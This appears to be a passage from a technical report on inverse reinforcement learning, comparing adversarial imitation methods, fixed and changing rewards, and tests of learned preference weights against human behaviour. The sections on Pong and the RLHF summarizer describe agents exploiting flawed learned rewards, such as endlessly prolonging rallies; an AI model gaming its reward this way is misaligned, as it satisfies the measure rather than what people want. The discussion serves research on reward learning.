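The main methods with a moving reward are adversarial. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016, and Justin Fu and colleagues followed with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the loop that both use:

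1. Let the current agent act, and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from people's.
3. Turn the classifier's output into a reward that is higher for pairs that look more like people's. Improve the agent's policy on this reward, then go back to step 1.

Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of time spent in state *s* taking action *a*. The log-odds of a perfect classifier are then

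$$\ell(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho_{people}(s,a)}{\rho_{agent}(s,a)}$$

AIRL uses $\ell$ itself as the reward, and GAIL uses $\log(1+e^{\ell})$. One can work out both by hand for the savers, who save in 69% of months whatever their current savings. The table shows the rewards for two of the four state-action pairs, without discounting.

| Agent saves in | AIRL: saving when savings are high | AIRL: spending when savings are low | GAIL: saving when savings are high | GAIL: spending when savings are low |
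|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of months | 0.64 | −0.96 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| 69% of months | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% of months | −0.53 | 2.26 | 0.46 | 2.36 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, yet the AIRL reward for saving changes sign. The changes are meant to push the agent towards people's behaviour from either side, but they make the reward at any one moment depend on the agent as well as on the people. GAIL learns a measure of similarity, and Blondé and colleagues stress that it isn't designed to recover the reward behind the demonstrations.

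A researcher can't run GAIL to the end and keep the final reward, because once the agent matches people, every action earns 0.69, as the middle row shows. A new agent trained on that frozen reward would do equally well by saving, spending or choosing between them at random.

AIRL gets round this by building the classifier from two parts, a reward function $f$ and the agent's own policy:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}$$

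The classifier's log-odds are then $f-\log\pi$. They fall to zero when the agent matches people, but $f$ becomes $\log\pi$, the replacement reward that van der Laan and colleagues use. A researcher can fix this $f$ and train a new agent on it, though that doesn't guarantee it will work in a different environment.

Adversarial training is often unstable in practice. Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL to video games, and their basic version never did better than random play on the Atari games. Training the classifier on more of the agent's past behaviour helped. Some versions then learned to accelerate and stay on the road in the racing game Enduro, but they still scored far below the demonstrator's 400-plus points. Seven years later, Chirra and colleagues still listed instability as the main weakness of adversarial methods, and said the non-adversarial alternatives had a mixed record.

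### How much of the trouble comes from movement

Blondé and colleagues looked for the cause in an off-policy version of GAIL, in which the agent stores its past experience and keeps learning from it. This greatly reduces how much the agent must interact with the environment, but the classifier now compares the demonstrations with a mixture of the agent's past policies, so the reward drifts as that mixture changes. The team trained agents on six simulated robots, from a double pendulum to a humanoid with 17 controls, using five random starting points per setting. Each agent had at most ten demonstrations, recorded from other trained agents and reduced to every twentieth step.

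A gradient penalty, which stops the classifier's output from changing sharply between similar inputs, mattered most. Without it, agents barely collected any reward. Two other common ways of restraining the classifier helped somewhat but left agents far below the demonstrator. With the penalty, agents came close to the demonstrator's score. The double pendulum, the easiest task, showed no such gap. A later, much larger study that trained over 500,000 agents found that ordinary regularizers such as dropout often work about as well.

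They then repeated the comparison with an agent that learned only from fresh experience. It reached peak performance even without the penalty, and did so sooner without it on two of the five robots tested. The reward was also changing in these runs, so a changing reward doesn't ruin training by itself. The failures seem to require a badly behaved reward combined with bootstrapping from stored experience. This somewhat weakens the case for fixed rewards. It is also unclear how much of the penalty's benefit comes from limiting how the reward changes during training, because the penalty smooths the reward across states and not directly across time.

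Tucker and colleagues rescale the changing reward by resetting its mean and standard deviation after each round of classifier training, and describe this as a partial remedy. Blondé and colleagues instead tried two methods that normalize the agent's returns or values. Neither improved on the baseline, and both performed significantly worse on two of the walking robots. They attribute this to the running averages used for normalizing, which still contain outdated rewards and so slow down value estimates that need to change quickly.

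### What a fixed reward restores, and what it doesn't

With $\hat w$ fixed, the agent faces a single optimization problem throughout training. As in the estimation step, each sweep of the Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one optimal value function, even if several policies tie for best. The agent's scores early and late in training are on the same scale, and two agents with different random starting points are attempting the same task. In a small problem, the researcher can compute the exact solution and check that the agent has found it.

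The shrinking factor is $\gamma$ for any weights, so training goes just as smoothly with wrong weights as with right ones. If the researcher swapped the savers' weights by mistake, to $w_{spend}=2$ and $w_{safe}=1$, training would settle just as quickly on a policy that saves in 25% of months.

Several ordinary difficulties of reinforcement learning also remain when the reward is fixed. The guarantee of a single solution applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so correcting one estimate disturbs others. Combining this kind of approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make estimates diverge even when the reward never changes, which is why researchers call the combination the "deadly triad".

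Exploration is another difficulty. The invented household does best to order a delivery when its cupboard is bare, although going hungry gives a higher reward on the first evening. An agent that has never ordered has no experience of the stocked evenings that follow, and fixing the weights doesn't make it try ordering.

The scale of the reward needs care when the weights come from a softmax model. The savers' weights predict saving in 69% of months only with a noise scale of 1. An agent that maximizes the same reward with no randomness saves every month, because $0.9\times2$ is more than 1. To reproduce people's behaviour, the researcher has to give the agent an entropy bonus with coefficient $\sigma$ and fix that coefficient along with the weights. Multiplying the reward by ten without changing the bonus would raise the log-odds from 0.8 to 8, and the agent would save in 99.97% of months.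 Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, which changes the policy in this case.

The zero point can matter too. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy if the process runs forever. But if the agent can end an episode, for instance by falling over, a reward that is always negative gives it an incentive to do so early. Blondé and colleagues note that with an always-positive reward, the agent may learn to do little more than stay alive.

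### Experiments with fixed and slowly changing rewards

The simplest fixed reward for imitation is 1 for any state-action pair that appears in the demonstrations and 0 for any other. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this is enough if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and reports that it works well on simulated control tasks. The demonstrations have to contain at least

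$$N\ge\max\{800\,|S|,\;450\log(2/\delta)\}\,\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}$$

steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\tau$ is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no set of state-action pairs differs by more than $\eta$ between the agent's long-run share of time and the demonstrator's. The proof also needs both of them to follow policies that eventually reach every part of the problem. The numbers are very conservative. For 100 states, $\tau=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the formula asks for a billion steps.

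The restriction to consistent demonstrators rules out most records of human choice. If the household orders a delivery twenty times for each time it walks, both actions are in the record and both earn 1, so an agent that always walks earns the maximum reward. Ciosek shows that no other fixed reward would solve this, because every such decision problem has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, so an agent maximizing reward alone need not reproduce the mixture. The entropy bonus avoids this limit by changing what the agent maximizes. Like behavioural cloning, Ciosek's method has no preference weights, so a match between the agent's behaviour and the household's can't be evidence for them.

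Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, learned a richer reward before training began. They added random noise to motion-capture recordings of people and trained a network to point from each noisy movement back to the original. This gives a score for how close any movement is to the recorded ones. A score learned with heavy noise can guide even an agent that still moves badly, while one learned with light noise is more exact. NEAR learns a score at each of fifty noise levels, and the agent moves to a lighter level when its returns have risen enough, or back to a heavier one if they fall. The fifty rewards stay fixed, but the agent's reward changes whenever it switches between them, and its returns often dropped when it did.

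NEAR was compared with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL, with each method trained five times per task. In walking, the agent's pose was on average 0.51 metres from the person's under both methods. In running, the average was 0.62 metres for NEAR and 0.65 for AMP. NEAR's movements were usually closer than AMP's to the person's in smoothness. NEAR did worse when it had a single recording to learn from, with errors of 0.66 against AMP's 0.41 for a mummy-style walk and 0.78 against 0.58 for a spinning kick. The two methods also build the reward differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping the reward fixed during training.

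In another of their experiments, the agent kept one noise level, and therefore one reward, throughout, which is closer to the procedure this report covers. The error was 0.49 in walking and 0.62 in running, practically the same as with switching. For a one-legged balancing pose, it was 1.38, against 0.94 with switching. But the standard deviation across the five runs with one reward was 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

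Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, defend the opposite approach of changing the reward throughout training, but only in controlled steps. In their theoretical version, the agent first finds the best policy for the current reward. The algorithm then looks for a new reward that makes the demonstrations more likely, with a penalty of $C$ times the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls from one round to the next if the agent finds the exact best policy in each round.

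This guarantee is weaker than it looks. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, the discounted totals of the demonstrator and the agent each change by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the estimated gain is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the gain is at most $20\epsilon$ and the penalty is more than $400\epsilon$. Followed literally, the rule would never change the reward, and the likelihood would never fall for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues say that $C$ is often too large in practice. Their working algorithm replaces it with a much smaller coefficient, which is adjusted during training, and uses approximate policies. The proof doesn't cover that algorithm, so it has to be judged by its results.

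The results are strong. On five simulated robots, with one demonstration each, the average scores over five runs were:

| Robot | Demonstrator | Controlled steps | GAIL | AIRL | Reward extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 997 | 991 | 421 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 508 | 281 | not run |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,158 | 73 | 686 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 | 14 | 7 |
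| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 1,299 | 2,251 | −107 |

But controlling the steps probably doesn't account for most of the advantage over GAIL and AIRL. An older non-adversarial method that changes the reward by plain gradient steps scored 5,383 on Ant and 11,873 on HalfCheetah. The new algorithm is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

The last column reports a method that, as Chen and colleagues describe it, extracts a reward from a copied policy and then trains an agent on that reward. Of the methods they compare, it is the closest to holding the weights fixed, and it did very badly. A single demonstration leaves most states unvisited, so the extracted reward may have been based on too little data. A method that keeps updating the reward can at least adjust it when the agent enters those states.

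### When a fixed reward leaves something out

In Christiano and colleagues' normal method, people compare clips of the agent's behaviour throughout training. To test what happens when the reward updates stop, the researchers also ran a variation in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. They ran it three times per Atari game, with about 5,500 comparisons. A program answered these using the true scores, so human error played no part.

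In Pong, where each player tries to get a ball past the other, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and very few won ones. The reward model learned that losing is bad and little else, so the agent could satisfy it by prolonging a rally indefinitely.

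A reward with only three weights, like the invented household's, can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop begins delivering single packets of instant noodles for a fee of 50p, in the usual five minutes. The noodles count as dinner but leave the cupboard bare. Eating them loses 1.5 points a night (0.5 for the fee and 1 for the time), or a discounted total of 15 if this continues forever, while ordering proper groceries whenever the cupboard is bare loses 16.25. The agent therefore eats noodles every night from then on. The weights may still fit the household's whole record perfectly, because nobody in it ever had this option and the features don't include what is for dinner.

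Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback should continue during training. In their schedule, people answer many questions early and fewer later, with the rate halving each time the amount of training doubles. Continued feedback changes the reward again, so a researcher who needs a fixed reward for the final test could work in rounds instead. In each round, they would train an agent, see which unfamiliar situations it reaches, ask people to choose between outcomes in those situations, and re-estimate the weights before starting a new agent from scratch. Only the last agent is used for the test, and the held-out record must not be used in any round.

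Another common remedy is to penalize the agent for straying from the data, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent's action probabilities equal those of a reference policy and grows as they move apart. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this penalty matters for a billion-parameter language model that writes summaries, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons, froze it, and trained the summarizer on it. A larger language model judged the resulting summaries against ones written by people.

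| Frozen reward model | KL penalty | Judged better than the human summary | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The summarizer won 25.6% of comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so training it on the ordinary reward without a penalty made it much worse.

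The pessimistic reward model is Xu and colleagues' own proposal. After the ordinary training, they repeatedly generate 64 summaries of a text, pick the one that the reward model scores highest, and adjust the model to lower that score relative to a reference summary. They also keep training the model to predict people's recorded comparisons, so that scores stay high only where the comparisons support them. The reward model then stays fixed while the summarizer trains. With this reward model, the summarizer could move far from the reference policy and still do well. The lead of 40.8% over 40.2% is too small to mean much, but the lead over 7.2% is large enough to matter.

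Both remedies make sense for an agent meant to serve people, but they interfere with testing the weights. A strong KL penalty towards recorded behaviour produces a match whatever the weights are. If the researcher set both of the savers' weights to zero and kept only the penalty, the agent would still save in exactly 69% of months. Pessimism deliberately moves the reward away from the best estimate of what people want. For comparing the agent with people, it seems better to train on the plain estimate and accept that the agent may do something strange, which would show the researcher that the reward is missing something.

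### A few weights or a frozen network

A short list of weights gives an agent fewer errors to exploit than a frozen neural network does. If the features are complete, the error in the household's reward is $(\hat w-w)\cdot f(s,a)$, which depends on the errors in only three weights. An agent might spend too much to save time, but it would do so consistently, and a person reading the weights could see why. A network with millions of parameters can be wrong in a different way in each situation, and an agent that searches for high rewards tends to find the situations the network overrates.

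Gaps in the data are also easier to notice when the reward has only a few weights. Suppose the Pong reward had been a weight on points won plus a weight on points lost. If the early clips contained hardly any won points, the first weight would have had a huge standard error. A single frozen network provides no such sign of missing data. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the comparisons and used the disagreement between the networks to choose which comparisons to ask people about next. A researcher with a frozen reward could use the same kind of disagreement as a rough sign of gaps in the data.

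However, a network can pick up considerations that nobody listed, which is why the Google Maps researchers reproduced more drives with one. The household's three weights could not represent the difference between noodles and a proper meal. Listed features are the better choice when the researcher knows what people attend to and mainly wants to find out how much each feature matters to them.

### How much a reward error can cost

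Suppose the fixed reward $\hat r$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward $r$ for every state and action. For any one policy, the discounted totals under the two rewards then differ by at most $\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon+\gamma^2\epsilon+\dots=\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat r$. The true loss from following $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

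$$V^r_{\pi^*}-V^r_{\hat\pi}=\left(V^r_{\pi^*}-V^{\hat r}_{\pi^*}\right)+\left(V^{\hat r}_{\pi^*}-V^{\hat r}_{\hat\pi}\right)+\left(V^{\hat r}_{\hat\pi}-V^r_{\hat\pi}\right)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Each outer part is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the middle part can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$. If training falls short of the best policy, the shortfall adds to the bound.

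For the savers, the 95% interval for $w_{safe}$ ran from about 1.5 to 2.5, so with $w_{spend}$ held at 1 the reward may be off by 0.5. The bound is then 10 points, which is too large to be useful because always saving and always spending differ by only 8. The actual loss is zero for an agent that maximizes reward without randomness, since saving every month is best for any $w_{safe}$ above 1.11. The bound is loose because it allows for errors that overstate the reward of the agent's policy and understate that of the best policy at every step.

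It also requires $\epsilon$ to hold in every state the agent might reach, including those that no person in the data visited. A researcher can work out such an $\epsilon$ for a few weights on features with known limits, provided no feature is missing, but usually can't for a neural reward model. The endless Pong rallies occurred in states where the error was large and nobody had measured it.

A small loss also doesn't imply similar behaviour. At $w_{safe}=1.10$ the deterministic agent always spends, and at 1.12 it always saves. Using the first weight when the second is true loses less than a tenth of a point in total, but every action is different. A researcher comparing behaviour therefore needs to know how much the uncertainty in the weights affects it.

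The direct way to see how uncertainty in the weights affects the trained agent is to draw several sets of weights from the posterior distribution, train a separate agent on each, and compare how much the agents differ. Each agent still has a fixed reward. Drawing new weights partway through one agent's training would make its reward change during training again, unless the agent can see the current weights as part of its state and they stay the same for the whole episode.

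The researcher should draw the weights jointly rather than independently. In the Bayesian example with 100 months of data, the savers' two weights were each uncertain by 0.5 or more, but they were correlated, because the data fix $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}$ fairly well. With the noise scale kept at 1, most agents trained on joint draws would save in 59% to 77% of months. Independent draws would widen the range to about 34% to 90%, and most of that spread would come from combinations of weights that the data rule out.

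An agent meant to help the savers may not need draws from the posterior. With a linear reward, the expected value of a policy over the posterior is $E[w]\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so one agent trained on the average weights has the highest expected value. Averaging the weights doesn't work for predicting behaviour, because the average of many agents' choices generally differs from the choices of an agent with average weights.

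Each set of weights also needs several training runs from different random starting points. NEAR's error on the mummy-style walk had a standard deviation of 0.39 metres across five runs with the same method and data, which is larger than the difference between NEAR's error and AMP's. If runs with identical weights differ as much as runs with different weights, the spread reflects the training algorithm and is very little evidence about the weights.

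## Comparing the agent's behaviour with people's over many periods

A researcher can check a trained agent against people in two ways. In the first, the researcher gives the agent a person's real history up to some month, compares what the agent would do next with what the person did, and repeats this for every month on record. In the second, the researcher starts the agent where the person started, lets it act on its own, and compares the whole rollout with what people did. An agent can do well on either test and badly on the other.

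### Small errors over a long run

The invented household orders a delivery whenever its cupboard is bare, which happens on a quarter of evenings. An agent that orders on only half of the evenings when it finds the cupboard bare, and misses dinner on the other half, makes the wrong choice on 12.5% of the household's own evenings. When the agent acts on its own, each missed dinner leaves the cupboard bare the next day, so it faces a bare cupboard on 40% of evenings and misses dinner on 20%. The next-choice test doesn't show this increase, because in that test the household keeps restocking.

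The difference can be much larger if the agent never recovers. Suppose it has a 1% chance each month of a mistake that takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it does everything wrong from then on. An early mistake spoils more months than a late one, and a longer rollout has more chances for a mistake, so the expected number of spoiled months at first grows with the square of the length. It is less than one in a year but about 51 in ten years, whereas a next-choice test over the same ten years would find an average of 1.2 errors. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* mentions this quadratic growth as a weakness of behavioural cloning. It doesn't occur in the savings example, where a mistake lasts only a month because next month's savings depend only on this month's action.

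A rule can also predict the next choice well but produce unrealistic behaviour when simulated over many periods. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, imagine two equally common types of people, one choosing the first of two options 90% of the time and the other 10%. The rule "do what this person did last time" predicts the next choice correctly 82% of the time, while a model that ignores history is right half the time. But a simulated person who follows the rule repeats their first choice in every later period, whereas the people in the example, of either type, switch 18% of the time.

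The right test for a set of weights depends on how they will be used. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tested one model of taxi drivers on three tasks: predicting the turn at the next intersection, the route to a known destination, and the destination from the first part of a route. A good score on predicting the next turn doesn't imply a good score on the other two tasks. For weights meant to reproduce behaviour over many periods, the rollout is the relevant test.

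### Averages, transitions, streaks and spread

Hess and van Cranenburgh point out that 27 trips, each made by one of six modes of transport, can form about $10^{21}$ different sequences. No dataset could show how often people produce each sequence, so researchers compare summaries of them.

The simplest summary is the average in each period, such as the share of people who save each month. Transitions show how often people save after a saving month and after a spending month. Streaks show how often people do the same thing several times in a row. The spread between people shows how much their totals differ.

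Three invented populations all save in 69% of months. In the first, everyone saves with probability 0.69 every month, like the savers in the earlier sections. In the second, people are also identical, but habit makes them more likely to save if they saved the month before. In the third, half the people save in 90% of months and the other half in 48%, and nobody has a habit.

| Population | Saves after saving | Saves after spending | Three saving months in a row | Six in a row | Standard deviation of saving months per person in a year |
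|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, no habit | 69% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| Identical, with habit | 75% | 55% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Two types | 75% | 55% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

The three-month streak has probability $0.69^3=0.33$ in the first population and $(0.9^3+0.48^3)/2=0.42$ in the third. An agent trained on the savers' weights behaves like the first population, so its average would match that of all three. Comparing transitions would show that the agent doesn't match the other two populations. It wouldn't distinguish those two from each other, but comparing long streaks and the spread between people could.

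In the two-type population, saving in one month predicts saving in the next because it is evidence of the person's type. After three saving months, the chance that someone is a heavy saver rises from 50% to 87%, and the chance that they save in the next month rises from 69% to 84%.

To reproduce this, the researcher needs two sets of weights. With $w_{spend}=1$ and the noise scale at 1, $w_{safe}$ is about 3.6 for the heavy savers and about 1.0 for the others. The pooled estimate of 2 fits neither group. Each simulated person must also keep the same weights for the whole rollout. If the program drew a new type for each person every month, the probability of the three-month streak would fall back to 0.33.

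The probability of a sequence of choices, such as a streak, is the product of the probabilities of each choice given all the earlier ones. For three saving months in a row among the two types, that is $0.69\times0.754\times0.807=0.42$. A model with exactly the right probabilities for every possible history would therefore produce the right rollouts. Real models have small errors and usually leave out part of the history, so good scores on next choices don't guarantee accurate rollouts.

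### Paths that match in shape but not in timing

Suppose one person saves for four months and then spends for six, and another saves for seven and then spends for three. Compared month by month, they differ in three of the ten. But both saved for a while and then stopped, and a researcher may want a measure that captures this similarity.

Dynamic time warping is such a measure. It matches each month of one record with one or more months of the other, without changing the order, and looks for the matching with the smallest total difference. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the two records, the smallest total up to months $i$ and $j$ is

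$$D(i,j)=|x_i-y_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

with $D(0,0)=0$ and every other starting value with $i=0$ or $j=0$ set to infinity. The three terms in the minimum correspond to moving forward in the first record, in the second, or in both. With saving as 1 and spending as 0, the two people above are at distance zero, because the first person's fourth month can match months four to seven of the second person's record. Someone who alternates between saving and spending for ten months is at distance 4 from the first person.

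Average paths can be misleading when people make the same change at different times. If ten people switch abruptly from saving to spending, one each month, the share of savers falls by ten percentage points a month. An agent whose probability of saving falls at the same rate would match this average exactly, although no person changes gradually.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a pattern of this kind in repeated public goods games. In each round, players decide how much money to put into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Average contributions usually decline over the rounds. In the ten-round games, time warping identified a group of players who contributed a lot and then abruptly stopped, some early and some late. A round-by-round distance split these players into several groups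 according to when they stopped.

Matching each group's typical path would still be a fairly weak test, because the six groups that Hausladen and colleagues found account for only 29.5% of the variation between paths. The mix of behaviours also depends on the game's length. Players who kept switching between cooperative and selfish play made up 41% of participants in seven-round games and 10% in twenty-round games, and no group in the thirty-round games met the definition. An agent that matched people's behaviour over seven rounds could therefore differ considerably from it in a thirty-round game.

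Time warping ignores some differences that matter. It gives a distance of zero between someone who saves for one month and then spends for nine and someone who saves for nine months and then spends for one. A researcher can limit how many months the matching can shift, and should also compare the averages. When timing itself matters, as it does for electricity use on a hot afternoon, a period-by-period comparison is better.

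### The right weights with the wrong noise

The savers' weights reproduce people's behaviour only if the agent's noise scale is also right. With a noise scale of 0.5 instead of 1, the agent's log-odds of saving are 1.6 rather than 0.8, so it saves in 83% of months. The table compares agents at three noise scales with people who save in 69% of months.

| Agent's noise scale | Months the agent saves | Three saving months in a row | Months in which agent and person do the same | Average log-probability of people's choices |
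|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.33 | 57% | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.58 | 63% | −0.68 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 69% | −∞ |

All three agents have the right weights, so a researcher would be wrong to blame the weights for the second or third agent's behaviour. Which agent is best depends on the measure. The agent without noise matches people's choices most often, because always guessing the likelier action gives the best chance of being right about a single choice, but it is the worst by every other measure in the table. Two real people from this population would make the same choice in only 57% of months, so this agent matches each person's monthly choices more often than another person would.

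The same conflict appears in the Google Maps results. In nine metropolitan areas, a reward with a separate weight for every road segment predicted the exact route in 49.3% of drives, compared with 45.5% for a linear reward with far fewer weights. But the first reward's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear one, because it gave much too little probability to the other routes that people took. Adding a neural network to the segment weights gave the best results on both measures, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.9. Google needs to recommend a good route, so exact matches are a sensible measure for its purpose. Someone simulating a city's traffic would care more about the probabilities, because drivers making the same trip don't all take the same route.

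### Agreement that the fitting guarantees

Maximum entropy estimation makes the model's feature totals equal people's, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that it does so whatever weights people have. For the savers, the features are the number of months in which they spend and the number in which their savings are high. A model fitted to them has to save 69% of the time, even if it is fitted to the two-type population, in which nobody saves 69% of the time. A match between the agent's average and people's is therefore no evidence for the weights. The three-month streak is a real test because it was not used in the fitting. When the population has two types, the model fails this test, predicting 0.33 when the observed value is 0.42.

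The researcher could add a feature that counts the third saving month in a row. The streaks would then match as well, and the test would have to use something else, such as the spread between people. Testing on new people from the same population only partly solves the problem, because their average will also be close to 69%, apart from sampling error, whether or not the model correctly describes how they choose.

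Although correct training guarantees a match, checking for one is still useful for finding mistakes. If the fitted model saves 69% of the time and the agent trained on its weights saves 83%, there is a mistake in the training, most likely in the noise scale.

Adversarial methods such as AIRL guarantee more, at least when training succeeds, because the classifier can no longer tell the agent's behaviour from people's. If the state includes recent actions, the classifier can also check short streaks. This was possible in Cofler and colleagues' study of Italian electricity use, where the state included the four previous consumption values. When they plotted how much electricity their inferred rewards favoured at each temperature, they also tuned the noise scale until average consumption equalled the households' real average, so the agreement in overall level is a result of the tuning.

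### Held-out people, later periods and new conditions

Holding out whole people tests whether the weights describe a population or only the people used to estimate them. Hess and van Cranenburgh did this with 11,022 trips recorded by the phones of 373 travellers. They divided the travellers into five groups and predicted each group's choices with models estimated on the other four. A model that let the weights differ between people fitted the estimation data 986 log-likelihood points better than a model with the same weights for everyone. But on single trips by held-out travellers, it gave the chosen mode of transport an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the simpler model.

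They attribute this to how the more flexible model explains repetition. People usually travel home by the same mode they used on the way out, for example because the car is parked at the other end. A model that allows only for lasting differences in taste counts some of this repetition as strong personal preference, so it overestimates how much people differ. This is like confusing the habit population in the table above with the two-type population. The more flexible model predicted better than the simpler one when it could use a traveller's own earlier trips, but newcomers have no recorded trips for it to use.

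Holding out later periods tests whether the weights still work for the same people as time passes. It is also the natural choice when people are learning. In *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study records of one person learning a task, where each choice depends on the earlier ones. Ordinary cross-validation hides scattered observations and predicts them from the rest. It doesn't suit such data, because the choices on either side of a hidden one reveal how much the person had learned by then. Aubert, Köhler and colleagues instead fit the models to the early choices and pick the one that best predicts the later ones.

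Aubert and colleagues prove that this works almost as well as it would with independent observations. With *n* held-out choices and *M* candidate models, having to pick a model adds error at most proportional to $(\log n+\log M)/n$, so a researcher can compare many models without needing vastly more data. However, their test predicts each later choice from the real choices before it, so a rollout over the same period would be a more demanding test.

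New conditions, such as a different price or a new rule, are the hardest test because the agent can't pass by repeating old behaviour. Field experiments are the cleanest way to run this test. Testing the agent in another season or city is milder and leaves more doubt about what else has changed.

Any held-out data become less useful for validation each time the researcher uses them to choose a setting. If the researcher trains agents with twenty different noise scales and keeps the one whose streaks best match those of the held-out people, they have used those people's streaks to fit the agent.

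### What to compare the match with

A measure of agreement means little without baselines. The most important is a pure imitator, which copies people's decisions without inferring a reward. For the savers, an imitator saves in 69% of months, the same share as the agent with the right weights. A tie like this gives no reason to trust the weights. If the imitator does clearly better, the behaviour contains some regularity that the reward or the assumed way of planning doesn't capture. An agent with good weights should match people better than the imitator when conditions change, or in long rollouts where the imitator reaches situations that its data didn't cover.

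A simple habit rule is an easier baseline to build and can be surprisingly hard to beat. For monthly saving it might be "do the same as last month", for electricity "use what you used at this hour last week", and for driving "take the fastest route".

The variation between people limits how closely an agent can be expected to match them. Suppose 200 people from the two-type population keep records for a year, and the researcher splits them at random into two halves. The standard deviation of the difference between the halves' saving rates is 3.4 percentage points. An agent whose saving rate is 2 points away from one half's is about as close to it as the other half is, so it would be unreasonable to require a closer match. Treating each month as an independent observation would give a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which is too small because months from the same person resemble each other.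 The researcher can calculate the same kind of benchmark for streaks, transitions or time-warping distances.

### Taxi and Google Maps routes

Both studies of driving inferred the reward from routes that people took. In Pittsburgh in 2008, Ziebart and colleagues split their GPS records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They estimated the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the rest. The model was given the start and end of each test trip and predicted the route between them.

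The researchers also counted the trips on which the predicted route matched at least 90% of the recorded route by distance. Their maximum entropy model did so on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. Two other methods of inferring a reward scored in between. Maximum margin planning reached 46.6%, and a model that applies a softmax rule separately at each junction reached 50.4%, or 50.8% when the researchers used its weights to find the route with the highest total reward. The maximum entropy model also assigned the recorded routes nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the junction-by-junction model.

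This is a fair test in one important respect, because the fitting forces the model to match the total miles on each type of road but doesn't force individual routes to overlap. But the researchers divided the data by trip and not by driver, so the result shows that the weights predict new trips by the same group of taxi drivers. It is little evidence about other people driving in Pittsburgh.

The Google Maps researchers used far more data, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The trips came from a two-week period, and the researchers split them by date. Worldwide, routes planned with the inferred reward exactly matched people's routes 49.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the fastest route. The inferred reward's advantage over the hand-designed rule was smaller in average overlap, measured as the road segments shared by the two routes divided by all the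 segments in either. Average overlap was 0.721 with the inferred reward, 0.691 with the hand-designed rule and 0.654 with the fastest route. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in the metropolitan areas, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

The split by date probably makes the test easier than it looks. Many people drive the same journeys every week, so some validation trips must be nearly identical to training trips, and a reward with a weight for every road segment can partly memorise them. The trips also came from people using navigation, to whom Google Maps had already suggested a route, so the data reflect earlier recommendations as well as preferences. How good a result 49.6% is also depends on how often two people making the same journey would choose the same route.

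A better match can come from something other than preferences. In one of the researchers' examples, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The learned segment weights included a large bonus for the gated stretch, which cancelled the error. The bonus makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't reflect a preference for the gate.

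The researchers also trained a separate model for each region and found that accuracy dropped when they tested it in the others. They take this as a sign that preferences are local. That seems likely, though differences in traffic or map data quality could also lower accuracy.

### Electricity use in Italy

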